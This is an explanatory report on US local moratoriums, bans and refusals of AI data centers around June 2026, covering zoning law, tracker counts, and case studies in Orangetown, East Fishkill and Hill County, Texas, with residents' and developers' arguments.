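# Local moratoriums on AI data centers in the United States in June 2026

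## Data centers, moratoriums and what local governments did in June 2026

A local moratorium on data centers is a legal pause, lasting a set number of months, during which a town, city or county stops accepting or approving applications to build them. In June 2026, local governments in Michigan, New York, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, South Carolina, Texas and Tennessee moved to pause, block or restrict data centers, with opposition coming from both parties. Some of these measures became law within the month, while others got no further than a proposal or a first vote. One Texas county repealed its pause after a developer sued.

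A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. Planners usually measure its size by the electric power it draws, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). In North Carolina, the planning director of Watauga County testified that a small data center uses 1 to 10 megawatts, as much as 700 to 7,000 homes, while a developer wants to build a 750-megawatt one in Chatham County. Both examples come from *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), part of an open dataset by Michael Bommarito. A "hyperscale" data center is a very large one, or a campus of them, usually drawing tens of megawatts or more, but there is no agreed threshold. *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, sets it at 5,000 servers. New York's governor chose 50 megawatts for a statewide pause in July, according to Jackson and Bernard's *How to Use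 Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

AI is the main reason data centers have grown larger. A company trains an AI model by splitting the work over thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so they work best on one site, and each draws far more power than an ordinary server chip. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that cities have hosted data centers for cloud services for decades, but that the AI campuses now under construction need much more land, energy and water, and that developers plan to put two-thirds of all new facilities in rural communities. American data centers consumed about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and consumption is projected to be 133% higher by 2030, according to Pew Research figures in the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026).

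What a local government controls is land. Zoning is local law on what owners may do with their land, where, and on what conditions, and through it a board can limit data centers to certain districts, demand a minimum distance from houses, or turn an application down. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* lists these powers along with outright prohibitions on building or expanding. A county's zoning generally covers only its unincorporated area, the land outside any city or town limits. (In Texas the county's governing board has the confusing name of commissioners court. It consists of a county judge and four commissioners, and is not a court of law.)

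Local governments have little control over electricity. State commissions approve the prices that regulated utilities charge households and businesses, and utilities, regional operators and state and federal regulators plan the grid. Route Fifty's *Data center moratoriums gain ground in states and cities* (2026) reports that when New York officials wanted data centers to pay their fair share for power, the proposal went through the state's Public Service Commission. A town board worried about electric bills can therefore act only indirectly, by keeping data centers out, though a city that owns its utility has more options. States can also override or forbid local land-use rules, a power called preemption. Michigan's zoning law, for instance, bars a local government from totally excluding a land use for which there is suitable land and a "demonstrated need."

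### The life of a moratorium

The planners who would have to write the rules often act first. On May 27 the planning commission of Silver Creek Township, Michigan, voted 7–0 to recommend a 12-month halt on data center applications, saying the zoning ordinance lacked standards for judging them. Silver Creek Township's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026) is written as a resolution but does not halt applications, which only the township board can do.

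The next step is public notice of a hearing. In New York, the Town of Lockport's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026), dated June 23, announces a July 8 hearing on an 18-month pause. A pause's planned length can determine whether a hearing is required. Wendell, North Carolina, had to hold one because its pause would run past 61 days. Hearings range from angry evening meetings to brief formalities. In Iowa, the Adams County Board of Supervisors' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) set the start for 9:15 a.m. on June 15, and the board's minutes (2026) show that the hearing closed at 9:31. Nobody had objected in writing. The speakers favored a pause and asked for a study committee and for public notice if a company showed interest.

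The board then votes on either a resolution, which takes a single vote, or an ordinance, which certain councils must pass two or three times. An ordinance that has passed only the first of these votes, called the first reading, is not yet law. The supervisors of Woodbury County, Iowa, approved their moratorium in a single 5–0 vote on June 23, according to the Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Minutes* (2026). Its provisions are typical. The moratorium defines data centers broadly, covers only unincorporated land, and lasts 12 months unless the board rescinds or extends it. It exempts facilities already in operation and applications that already have all their final approvals (Woodbury County Board of Supervisors, 2026). Such exemptions follow from vested rights, a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when it was filed or approved.

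While applications are frozen, local governments study data centers and write rules for them. Texas Township, Michigan, told its planners to examine farmland, the electrical grid, water supply, noise, heat discharge and light pollution (Delaney, 2026, *Kalamazoo County's Texas Township enacts 12-month data center moratorium*). Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, says officials usually start with the master plan, the long-range document that guides zoning, to see where a data center could fit (Michigan Public, 2026, *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*). They then commission studies of water, electric capacity and noise, and draft zoning text that sets which types of data center each district allows and the standards for each type. Courts consider whether the length of the pause is reasonable for that work. Patterson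 thinks six months to a year is "pretty tight" for the drafting, though courts have generally accepted pauses of that length.

How a moratorium ends depends on whether the local government uses the pause to write new rules. Older pauses in North Carolina show how this can turn out, since they have already ended, though most covered cryptocurrency mining, a similar use of land. Henderson County paused for 60 days in 2023 and now requires a special permit, with limits on noise and minimum distances. Buncombe County needed an extension of about a year. Cherokee County's pause expired, and when a commissioner later asked the board to renew it and add AI data centers, the board did nothing. Local governments are still extending their pauses. On November 9, 2026, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its data center pause to June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers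 after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

### Pauses, bans, refusals and resolutions

Reporters use the word "ban" loosely, even for a 90-day pause, but a true ban has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one on June 2 with 90% in favor. Clay County, North Carolina, replaced a temporary pause on cryptocurrency mining with a permanent ban, then permanently banned commercial data centers in January 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), an E&E News survey from August, found that most local moratoriums were meant to give officials time to write standards. GatherGov, a company that tracks local government meetings, argues that many pauses are turning into "a permanent ban wearing a temporary label," which may be true of some. Readers can tell the difference by checking whether officials are drafting rules. In Dexter Township, Michigan, the planning commission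 was reviewing draft text on June 23, midway through a 180-day pause (Dexter Township, *Public Participation Encouraged at Upcoming Planning Commission Meetings*, 2026).

Unlike a moratorium, refusing a single project leaves the next developer free to apply, because the council or board votes down only one rezoning or permit. City councils in Arizona unanimously rejected major AI projects (Morton 2026, *Siting and Land Use*). MultiState, a firm that monitors state and local legislation, judged in March that protests and refusals had disrupted the industry more than moratoriums had. That is plausible because a refusal always affects an actual project, which a moratorium often does not.

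A board can also pass a resolution that only expresses a view. St. Lawrence County, New York, did this on June 1 instead of adopting a moratorium. But a resolution can also be binding, as Woodbury County's was.

### The actions in the eight states

Two Iowa counties, Plymouth and Sioux, placed moratoriums on data centers on June 16 (KLEM, *Plymouth County supervisors approve one-year data center moratorium*, 2026; Hayworth, *More NW Iowa counties joining Woodbury in placing moratoriums on data centers*, 2026). Saline Township, Michigan, halted all industrial development except renewable energy (The Sun Times News, *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues*, 2026). The town board in Orangetown, New York, was still considering a pause on June 9 (Hopwood, *Data center fight grows in Orangetown as moratoriums loom*, 2026) and approved one on August 25 (Gillis,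 *Orangetown Board approves moratorium on new data center applications*, 2026). Hill County, Texas, had approved a one-year pause in May. *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes hours of testimony before that vote.

For Georgia, Kansas, South Carolina and Tennessee, the table relies on ArcaMax's June 2 report about a vote in May, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (August 2026), Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) and Greenwood's November report. Those four rows do not establish a vote in June. In the last column, "by its terms" means that the pause as adopted runs past December 2026, though a board may have changed it since.

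| Place | Date | Instrument | Length | Status in June 2026 | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | June 10 | Moratorium on industrial development | 1 year | Adopted | In force by its terms, to June 2027 | The Sun Times News |
| Texas Township, Michigan | Week of June 22 | Moratorium | 12 months from July 5, or until new zoning | Adopted | In force by its terms, unless new zoning has replaced it | Delaney |
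| Silver Creek Township, Michigan | May 27 | Planners' recommendation of a moratorium | 12 months | Proposed | Board decision unconfirmed | Silver Creek Township |
| Orangetown, New York | June 9 | Moratorium | 6 months | Proposed | Adopted August 25; in force by its terms, to February 2027 | Hopwood; Gillis |
| Perth, New York | June 4 | Moratorium | 1 year | Adopted | In force by its terms, to June 2027 | Rockefeller Institute of Government |
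| St. Lawrence County, New York | June 1 | Non-binding resolution | None | Adopted | No pause resulted from it | Rockefeller Institute of Government |
| Lockport (town), New York | June 23 | Notice of hearing on a moratorium | 18 months | Proposed | Outcome unconfirmed | Town of Lockport |
| Adams County, Iowa | June 15 | Moratorium, Resolution 2026-25 | 24 months in the notice | Before the board after the hearing | Final vote unconfirmed | Adams County Board of Supervisors |
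| Plymouth County, Iowa | June 16 | Moratorium on large data centers and industrial batteries | 1 year | Adopted | In force by its terms, to June 16, 2027 | KLEM |
| Sioux County, Iowa | June 16 | Moratorium | 1 year | Adopted | In force by its terms, to June 2027 | Hayworth |
| Woodbury County, Iowa | June 23 | Moratorium | 12 months | Adopted | In force by its terms, to June 2027 | Woodbury County Board of Supervisors |
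| Hill County, Texas | May 12 | Moratorium | 1 year | Repealed after a developer sued | Repealed | Bloomberg Government (for the May vote) |
| San Marcos, Texas | June | Ban | No end date | Adopted 4–3 | No later change confirmed | GatherGov |
| Camden County, Georgia | May | Moratorium | 6 months | In force | Ended in November unless extended | ArcaMax |
| Gardner, Kansas | By August | Proposed moratorium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Proposal failed | Route Fifty |
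| York County, South Carolina | By September | Rules on data centers in preparation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed since September | Data Center Watch |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Before November | Moratorium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | In place on November 11; permanent rules in preparation | Greenwood |

The Rockefeller Institute dates the Perth vote to 2025, which is probably an error for 2026, since its survey covers very recent actions. Outside the eight states, Seattle's council approved a one-year moratorium, and on June 4 the board of Dane County, Wisconsin, voted for an 18-month moratorium on hyperscale projects in unincorporated areas, subject to the county executive's signature, according to WisBusiness' *Dane County Board* (2026).

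Several of the month's actions did not halt any project. Saline Township's pause did not apply to the large data center already under construction there, where the township's engineers had two inspectors on site every day. Adams County had no known data centers. Woodbury County had a likely project nearby, but the small city of Salix had annexed about 950 acres of farmland that spring, which put the site outside the county's zoning authority. Siouxland Public Media (2026) reported that no county moratorium could stop it. WAMC's *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Orangetown did not act until August, and that its pause did not apply to the expansion that had brought residents to the meetings.

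The national picture is similar. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed more than 300 moratoriums project by project and concluded in October that they would probably delay three projects, which account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in the affected areas. Most of the moratoriums did not apply to a project's site or permit, or did not overlap with its timeline. The audit, reported in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, excludes a separate pause by Texas's environmental regulator. It also covers only known projects, so it does not count developers who never applied because of a moratorium.

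### How many moratoriums there are

No official body keeps a count, and the private ones differ by a factor of several because they count different things.

Counts of local restrictions on data centers were still small before June. Early in the year, Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, had recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or other restrictive ordinance. In March, MultiState reported only "dozens." A tracker cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* listed 69 jurisdictions in the spring, 50 of them with active bans and four with permanent ones. That count was almost certainly too low, because the report that accompanies Bommarito's dataset, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), lists at least 24 data center pauses in Georgia and 34 in Michigan by April, a total of at least 58 in two states alone.

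The dataset had 222 entries in April, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Bommarito, 2026) dates more than 130 of the moratoriums to the first four months of 2026. Neither number is a count of data center pauses, because the *Codebook* assigns a row to each legal instrument, including proposals, and the *Methodology* extends the search to battery storage, solar, wind and cryptocurrency mining. The dataset's strength is its detail on each case.

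By the end of June, the technology news outlet The Information had counted more than 300 temporary and permanent bans since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). The August figures vary widely. Aton reported that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. The National League of Cities, an association of municipal governments, found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or permanent ban, and three permanent bans. Its list is a substantial undercount, since Michigan Public had counted at least 52 communities with moratoriums in Michigan by June 29, and a Georgia Tech tracker had almost 40 in Georgia. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a much higher total from Heatmap of over 530 local laws that ban or restrict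 data centers. Tilton, using records from the mapping group FracTracker Alliance, counted nearly 700 measures, 84% of them enacted, but these include zoning updates and other protective ordinances.

The most recent national count of places is from October 7, when *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban. The Information's count in June was 300, which suggests growth of more than half in a little over three months. The comparison is rough because The Information counted measures rather than places, but both counts leave out ordinary zoning changes. The number has probably risen since October 7. In California alone, local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October, according to *California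 cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026). Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures on data centers by November 4, and 46 of those votes favored tighter control.

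## The case for a pause, as residents and town boards make it

Supporters of a pause argue mainly that towns need more time and information. Many zoning codes predate hyperscale data centers and do not mention them, so a board that receives an application has no standards for judging it. An approval is effectively permanent, because a town cannot take it back once builders have poured the concrete. Residents often learn of a project only after its developer has worked on it for months. Supporters also say a pause would do little harm to a sound project, which would still be sound a year later. Officials who favor development can accept this case too, because it does not depend on data centers being harmful.

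Nicholas D'Alessandro, the supervisor, or elected head, of East Fishkill in New York's Hudson Valley, defended a proposed moratorium at a hearing on June 25 while listing the jobs, investment and tax base his board had brought in. He called the pause a "time out" to study the effects of data centers on infrastructure and the environment, according to the minutes (Town of East Fishkill, 2026). Another board member, Marianne Flores, wanted a task force of residents, officials, engineers and utilities to use the pause to study whether the town's infrastructure could support a data center, what setbacks and noise limits the zoning should require, and what the town would gain or lose financially.

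### Old codes and permanent buildings

A zoning code that does not mention data centers may still allow them. East Fishkill's table of permitted uses does not include them, but the town's attorney, Thomas Wood, warned that an applicant could argue to the zoning board that a data center resembles an industrial use the table allows.

Something similar seems to have happened in Orangetown, farther south in the Hudson Valley. Traster reports in *Town of Orangetown Hires Consultant To Study Data Center Moratorium* that the town's light industrial district does not specifically permit data centers, and that the town relies on a building inspector's determination from 17 years ago. David Rosen, a neighbor who leads a coalition against one project there, says nobody has produced this determination in writing. If the town's account is right, one official's reading of the code allowed data centers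 in the district when the elected board had written no rules for them.

If a town keeps accepting applications while it writes new rules, a developer who files early enough may acquire vested rights under the old code. A moratorium also gives the board a deadline, because it expires. Orangetown's history suggests that a deadline could help. The town's latest comprehensive plan considered data centers as a conditional use, which a developer may build only on terms the town sets, but by June the Town Board had not acted on the idea.

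Fear of permanent loss was strong in East Fishkill. "Once it's gone we can never get it back," said Alan Tinter, who wanted the town to stop industrial overbuilding generally. Several speakers brought up an earlier case of contamination. Craig Bernardini, who lives a mile from the site, said IBM was responsible for industrial solvents that poisoned 60 household wells there. Pamela Henry, who described herself as a victim of the IBM contamination, said her water had become so expensive that she flushes less often. These accounts show how long an industrial decision can affect residents and why people there distrust developers' assurances, though they are not evidence that a data center would pollute a well.

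The case for waiting is that delaying a good project by some months is a smaller mistake than approving a bad one that the town may have to live with for decades. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the developer waits. If the developer builds somewhere else, the town loses the project and its tax revenue for good. A pause therefore does the least harm where nobody has applied, and the most where a company has already bought land, designed its buildings and arranged for power.

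### Project Patriot

In July 2025 the commissioners court of Hood County, a rural county of 62,000 people southwest of Fort Worth, Texas, voted to support a business without knowing what it was. The agenda listed it as "Project Patriot" and described "a proposed large capital investment" with 60 permanent, high-wage jobs. Martinez (2026), in *Eight data centers threaten to transform this small Texas county*, reports that County Judge Ron Massingill wanted a nonbinding vote to signal that the county would welcome the company and was willing to waive the company's property taxes. Nobody at the meeting called it a data center. An economic development official from the city of Granbury, which later annexed the project, said she could not answer the commissioners' questions because she was under a nondisclosure agreement.

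The court approved the letter of support 3–1. Commissioner Nannette Samuelson, who voted no, said, "we are setting ourselves up for big industry." Massingill reasoned that the county had little authority over private business, so a tax exemption might be all it could offer in return for requests such as beautifying the site and limiting the effect on neighbors. He may have been right about the county's weak position, but commissioners who do not know what a company will build can hardly tell what a tax waiver is worth to it or what to ask for in return.

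Weeks later, representatives of a different project met privately with another commissioner, Dave Eagle, and also asked for a tax waiver. He refused. "They were trying to take advantage of country bumpkins," he told Martinez. Between December and April, developers submitted seven data center plans to the county under names such as "Fort Spunky" and "Project Panther," which hid which technology companies would run them.

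Only one of the seven plans estimated how much power the data center would use, and two had no projection of water consumption. Some of the available figures were disputed. According to the minutes of a local water district, the developer of Comanche Circle, a 2,100-acre project, requested 150,000 gallons a day, about as much as 500 households use. The developer later told Martinez that this number was wrong and that his three data centers together would need less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day.

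Elsewhere in Texas, a resident had to find out on his own that a project existed. *Why it's so hard to find information about Texas data centers* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026) follows Mason McCallister, a realtor who noticed survey markers near his home in Bells, north of Dallas. County agendas did not mention a project, and several local officials told him they knew nothing about one. He searched property records and questioned his neighbors, and his grandmother chased a man down at church to ask whether he had sold his land. McCallister eventually mapped the companies that had contracts with landowners around him, including Black Mountain, an energy and digital infrastructure group. He then found a power plant permit from a company with the same address as Black Mountain. For McCallister's neighbors, the secrecy meant that land could change hands before any public discussion, though developers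 may have ordinary commercial reasons for it, such as keeping land prices down while they are still buying.

Secrecy is a more direct argument for disclosure rules than for a moratorium, because a moratorium does not release anyone from a nondisclosure agreement. Hood County, where commissioners twice voted down a pause and developers have since sued, tightened its rules in March without one. Large industrial projects there must now give details of their water sources, energy use and drainage. A pause does give more time to a board that has only just found out what is being proposed. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide for local governments, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have a real chance to hear about a project and respond.

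### Orangetown, New York

Orangetown approved its first data center, for the financial company Bloomberg, in 2009, long before the AI boom. Town supervisor Teresa Kenny recalls that Orangetown was thrilled. Four more data centers followed, and residents have since complained about noise, according to *Data Center Moratorium Proposed in Orangetown* (Garvey, 2026). One of them, a Ms. Fan from Bergen County, just across the New Jersey border, said that noise from the Bloomberg building typically exceeds 75 to 80 decibels for eight hours on Thursdays and Saturdays. The town's inspector had visited on a Tuesday, when the building was quiet.

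The immediate cause of the proposal was DataBank, a company with more than 65 data centers in the United States. In May it held a ribbon-cutting for a 20-megawatt, 145,000-square-foot building in Orangeburg, a hamlet within the town, and it wanted to build a second on the same property, near the Lake Tappan reservoir. In March it had reduced the planned second building to 77,862 square feet and dropped plans for a new electrical substation. This did not satisfy opponents, who had been packing hearings of the planning board, which decides individual applications. The state legislature had also just passed a bill for a statewide moratorium.

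On June 9 the Town Board discussed a moratorium but did not enact one. It voted unanimously to pay AKRF, a planning consultancy, $31,000 to draft the moratorium law, analyze land use and environmental concerns, and prepare changes to the zoning text and map. The planning board had already hired the firm to help review DataBank's environmental documents. The contract covered permanent zoning as well as the pause, which is good reason to believe the Town Board's statement that it wanted time to write rules.

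The proposed law would apply only to data center applications that arrived after it took effect, so it exempted DataBank's, which most of the audience had come to oppose. Chris Kielbiowski, an Orangeburg resident, called the exemption "clearly a carve-out" that protected the developer. Kenny replied that the Town Board could not legally interfere with the planning board. Rosen answered that "enacting zoning and land-use regulation is not interference" but the Town Board's own responsibility. He had a point, since passing a law for all pending projects is different from telling the planning board how to decide one of them. But a law that stopped DataBank in the middle of its review would have given the company an obvious reason to sue. Its chief executive, Raul Martynek, complained to Hopwood that the industry was "being singled out."

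New York towns enact moratoriums as local laws, which takes longer than passing a resolution. A town must give public notice and hold a hearing before it votes. The Town of York, in the west of the state, proposed *A Local Law Imposing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*, which cites the state constitution, the Municipal Home Rule Law and the Town Law as its authority. York's notice dates from a June 9 board meeting, and the hearing took place on July 14, according to the town's *Public Hearing* (2026).

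The notice also limits what the board can do afterward. Wood explained in East Fishkill that a board may weaken its proposal after the hearing, but has to advertise again if it wants to lengthen the moratorium or make it stricter. He added that courts expect a moratorium to have a specific purpose and the town to work toward it and finish as quickly as it can. Several East Fishkill residents wanted more than the proposed three years, and one asked for at least ten. Wood thought a court would probably reject even five.

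While AKRF worked on Orangetown's law, the planning board took up the DataBank expansion on July 8. Protesters outside chanted "Stop DataBank," and inside, company officials blamed misinformation for the public's concern, according to News 12's *Crowds pack Orangetown Town Hall* (2026). The same report mistakenly describes the moratorium as already adopted, but the Town Board did not vote on it until seven weeks later. The planning board voted to require an environmental review, which DataBank had hoped to avoid, as Guerra reported in *Orangetown Planning Board denies DataBank's request to avoid environmental review* (2026).

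Campaigners rallied outside Town Hall before the public hearing on the moratorium on August 25, eleven weeks after the June meeting. Food & Water Watch's *Orangetown Passes Six-Month Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026), a statement from an environmental group that helped lead the campaign, mentions dozens of public comments and hundreds of letters asking the board to also pause DataBank's application. Matt Heinlen of Old Tappan, New Jersey, whose property would border the expansion, said, "I'm not against data centers," WAMC reported. He objected to building one beside a drinking water reservoir, close to houses and on top of wetlands.

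The board approved a six-month pause that night. It covers new applications for data centers and battery storage, but not DataBank's application. Kenny told critics who called the pause a show that other companies wanted to come to Orangetown because the infrastructure they needed was already there. That is a fair answer if those companies really were going to apply, but she did not name any of them.

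The planning board required a detailed environmental impact statement for DataBank's expansion. According to a draft, construction would clear 2 acres of forest and a tenth of an acre of wetland. The second building would raise the site's demand for power by 50%. Gillis reports that the review could take six months to a year, so DataBank, whose project is the only one exempt from the moratorium, may wait longer for a decision than a new developer waits for the moratorium to end.

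That weakens the complaint that Orangetown protected the developer and makes six months look like a modest delay for the industry. But the review does not guarantee a refusal, and opponents cannot count on the state. Beth Davidson, who chairs Rockland County's environmental committee, noted that the governor's July order does not apply to the expansion because the order covers only projects of 50 megawatts or more. Nearby Clarkstown adopted its own six-month pause in September, covering AI data centers and some large housing, commercial and industrial projects, according to News 12's *Clarkstown pauses large developments and AI data centers for six months* (2026).

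East Fishkill proposed a much longer pause of three years for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, although nobody had applied to build one. A developer, Treetop Companies, had asked the state's grid operator to study a 1-gigawatt project on the edge of town, where D'Alessandro said only 50 megawatts were available. News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the board was expected to adopt the pause on June 25, but the result of the vote is unconfirmed.

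### Whether a pause is a ban under another name

The obvious objection is that supporters want to keep data centers out, not study them, and ask for a pause because a court would accept one but not a ban. Some of the East Fishkill speakers more or less admitted this. Henry wanted the town to prevent the project "not for three years, but forever." D'Alessandro, an official, has probably made up his mind. He told News 12 that he did not see a future for large data centers in the Hudson Valley, and he said at the hearing that the town needed experts "so we prove our point if we pass legislation."

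Supporters first answer that a moratorium is legally different from a ban, and Prism (2026), a news outlet sympathetic to the campaigns, also says that it is not a ban. Wood told the East Fishkill audience, "You cannot just exclude things unless you have a basis for it." The board had received a letter that day from the property owner's lawyers objecting to the length of the pause, and Wood expected a court challenge.

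Lawyers in Massachusetts draw the same distinction. In June, Holyoke's city council chose a ban over a possible two-year moratorium. Its president, Tessa Murphy-Romboletti, voted against the ban and argued that a moratorium was legally safer. According to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban* (2026), she cited advice from the city's lawyers that the state attorney general's office had approved another community's moratorium because it was limited in scope and duration. The legal difference is therefore real, but it gives people who want a ban a good reason to ask for a pause instead.

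They also answer that nobody can know in advance what the study will find. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch told Prism that the best moratoriums are long and require detailed studies, because hurried studies lead to bad policy. D'Alessandro, who has doubts about large projects, said in May that smaller data centers might have a place in East Fishkill and advised against ruling them all out. The AI Now Institute concedes that a pause may end in a ban, as it did in Groton, Connecticut. Groton paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, and later banned those larger than 12,500. The permanent rule was slightly looser than the pause, but it would still exclude a building one-sixth the size of DataBank's reduced expansion.

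Stevie Henning, a 20-year-old resident, asked the East Fishkill board whether developers would use the three-year pause to prepare and then start building. Tom Franco, a board member, replied, "The pause is so that we can get our stuff together." Shantha Thanglah, a councilman from the neighboring Town of Poughkeepsie who had drafted a moratorium there, agreed that a pause solves nothing unless the town uses it to write a law. He also warned that the longer a pause lasts, the easier it is for an owner to challenge.

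The objection fits some of these pauses better than others. Orangetown's is hard to call a ban, since it lasts six months, exempts the only expansion under review, and comes with a paid contract to rewrite the zoning. East Fishkill's three-year pause is more open to the objection because of how the board chose its length. Wood told the hearing that the board had started from three years because the state's bill originally proposed a pause of that length. The legislature later cut the pause in the bill to one year, but the town kept its at three.

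## The case for building, as developers and landowners make it

Developers object to a pause mainly because it changes the rules after they have spent money relying on them. They also argue that everyone uses data centers, that the buildings bring in tax revenue while needing few public services, and that landowners have a right to use or sell their property within the law. The industry's national lobby is the Data Center Coalition, whose members own, operate or lease large data centers.

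### Everyday services, taxes and property

In Marfa Public Radio's *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*, Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president of state policy, says data centers handle "every telehealth appointment, every electronic health care record, every online classroom," as well as banking and military work. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* similarly lists 911 call centers, air traffic control and payrolls. The argument also has a moral side, which is that people who use these services every day but refuse a data center nearby are leaving some other town to put up with it.

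Services such as online shopping and hospital records are a good reason to have data centers, but a weaker reason to build the largest new campuses, because a moratorium does not shut down the data centers that already run them. According to the Data Center Coalition's *Data Center FAQs*, computing output rose 550% from 2010 to 2018 while data centers' electricity use rose only 6%. These services therefore spread for years without much extra power, and the need for gigawatt campuses now comes mainly from AI. But everyday services are getting harder to separate from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that consumers and firms are adopting AI rapidly, even if most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

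The tax argument is that data centers hold very expensive equipment and employ few people, so they add to the tax base and, unlike housing developments, bring hardly any children who need schools. DC BLOX, a developer in the Southeast, promises benefits "without the same daily public-service demands" as other large developments in its fact sheet *Economic Benefits of Data Centers* (2026). The National Taxpayers Union's *15 myths about data centers* specifically mentions schools and emergency rooms. The coalition's favorite example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where it says data centers occupied 3% of the land in 2024 and paid 38% of the county's tax revenue. Few towns can expect that much, and how much they keep depends on the tax breaks they give. Data centers also create few permanent jobs, which the coalition itself puts at dozens to hundreds for each one.

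Landowners have a simpler interest, which is selling their land at a high price. In Hill County, Texas, one developer agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for farmland and other rural land, or about $10 million for 100 acres. If the county stops the project, the owner may lose the sale so that the neighbors can keep their view and quiet. The owner can fairly ask why the neighbors should get that benefit without paying for it.

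The coalition also says that companies "can only build projects where they are authorized to do so" by local zoning. In many places the zoning allows data centers by right, so a project that meets the written standards needs little or no further approval. DC BLOX goes further and promises that its data centers will cause less traffic and burden than the zoning already permits. This comparison is reasonable if the likely alternative is a warehouse with all-day truck traffic.

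However, zoning does not guarantee that the rules will never change, and the neighbors own property too. A data center can also be "authorized" by a minor administrative decision, which in Orangetown was apparently a building inspector's determination from 17 years earlier. The property argument is strongest where elected officials deliberately allowed data centers and a company then bought land because of it.

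### What a delay costs

Developers often secure land with an option, a contract that lets them buy at an agreed price before an agreed date. This costs much less than buying the land outright. The law firm A&O Shearman says lenders at this early stage traditionally rely on the value of the land. For construction, developers raise "non-recourse" debt, which lenders can recover only from the project. Those lenders therefore have good reason to ask whether the county might still stop it.

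Electricity is often the harder problem. Kassir (2026), in *A Question of Fit*, a Caltech paper on data centers and community priorities, writes that a grid connection can take years and that a faster one may be worth more to a developer than any tax abatement. In New York, data centers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts by May 2026, more than 8 of which entered the queue in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

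A local pause can disrupt the rest of a project's schedule. Texas regulators, for example, proposed rules this year for new connections of 75 megawatts or more. Before the state's grid operator, ERCOT, studied a connection, the developer would have to prove control of the site through a deed, purchase option or lease, according to an article on Mondaq. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the developer would also have to report its progress on state and local permits. It would pay a study fee of $300,000 for a project above 250 megawatts and post security of $50,000 per megawatt. Once ERCOT finished the study, the developer would have 30 days to sign a connection agreement.

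If a county paused applications for a year in the middle of this process, the developer might have to sign the agreement before the pause ended, or withdraw and lose part of its deposit. Latitude Media reports that companies fought over how large that part should be. The draft rules set it at 80%. Some in the industry called this a penalty and proposed 20%, while Google and the developer Lancium suggested capping the loss at $6.5 million and applying it only after a first study had shown that the project could work.

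Developers also risk having nowhere to put their equipment if they order it early, but they may pay more if they wait. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have climbed for memory chips and other data center inputs. In *Machines Fight Back* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates now advises investors, contractors and equipment suppliers to expect long-running local opposition and to write contracts that specify who bears the loss.

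The cost of a delay depends greatly on when it comes. A company that holds only options on land can wait fairly cheaply if the landowners will extend them. Waiting is expensive once a company has borrowed for construction, but by then it usually has its final approvals, and moratoriums usually exempt projects that have them. Developers have the strongest complaint when they have posted deposits and paid for studies but have no approval yet.

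### Project Aquila in Hill County, Texas

Hill County's pause is one example of these costs. The developer, RCM Hill, wanted to build a 1,235-megawatt data center called Project Aquila near Hillsboro. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) states that the company had worked on the project for more than 16 months and spent nearly $1 million on legal entitlements and contracts to buy more than 800 acres. The land would cost more than $80 million, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

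On May 12, 2026, the county's commissioners voted 3–2 to pause data center construction for a year. RCM Hill sued for $100 million on May 27. The company said the pause threatened its ability to meet the state's standards for requesting a grid connection, the Texas Tribune (2026) reports. By June 5 the commissioners had unanimously repealed the pause. RCM Hill later dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 of the company's legal fees, KXXV reports.

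Under the proposed Texas rules, RCM Hill might next have had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $61.75 million for Project Aquila. If it then withdrew, it would lose $49.4 million under the 80% rule, $12.35 million under the 20% alternative, or at most $6.5 million under the Google and Lancium proposal. The company had spent less than $1 million by the time it sued, so it had probably not posted a deposit of this size.

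Hill County therefore acted when the developer had spent fairly little. RCM Hill asked for about a hundred times that amount for the lost opportunity because, in its view, the pause had made its rights to buy the land worthless. A one-year pause might have destroyed the opportunity if the landowners had sold to someone else or the company had missed its chance to connect, but RCM Hill never had to show this in court. A pause imposed after the company had posted its deposit would have put much more money at risk, perhaps 50 times what it had spent by May.

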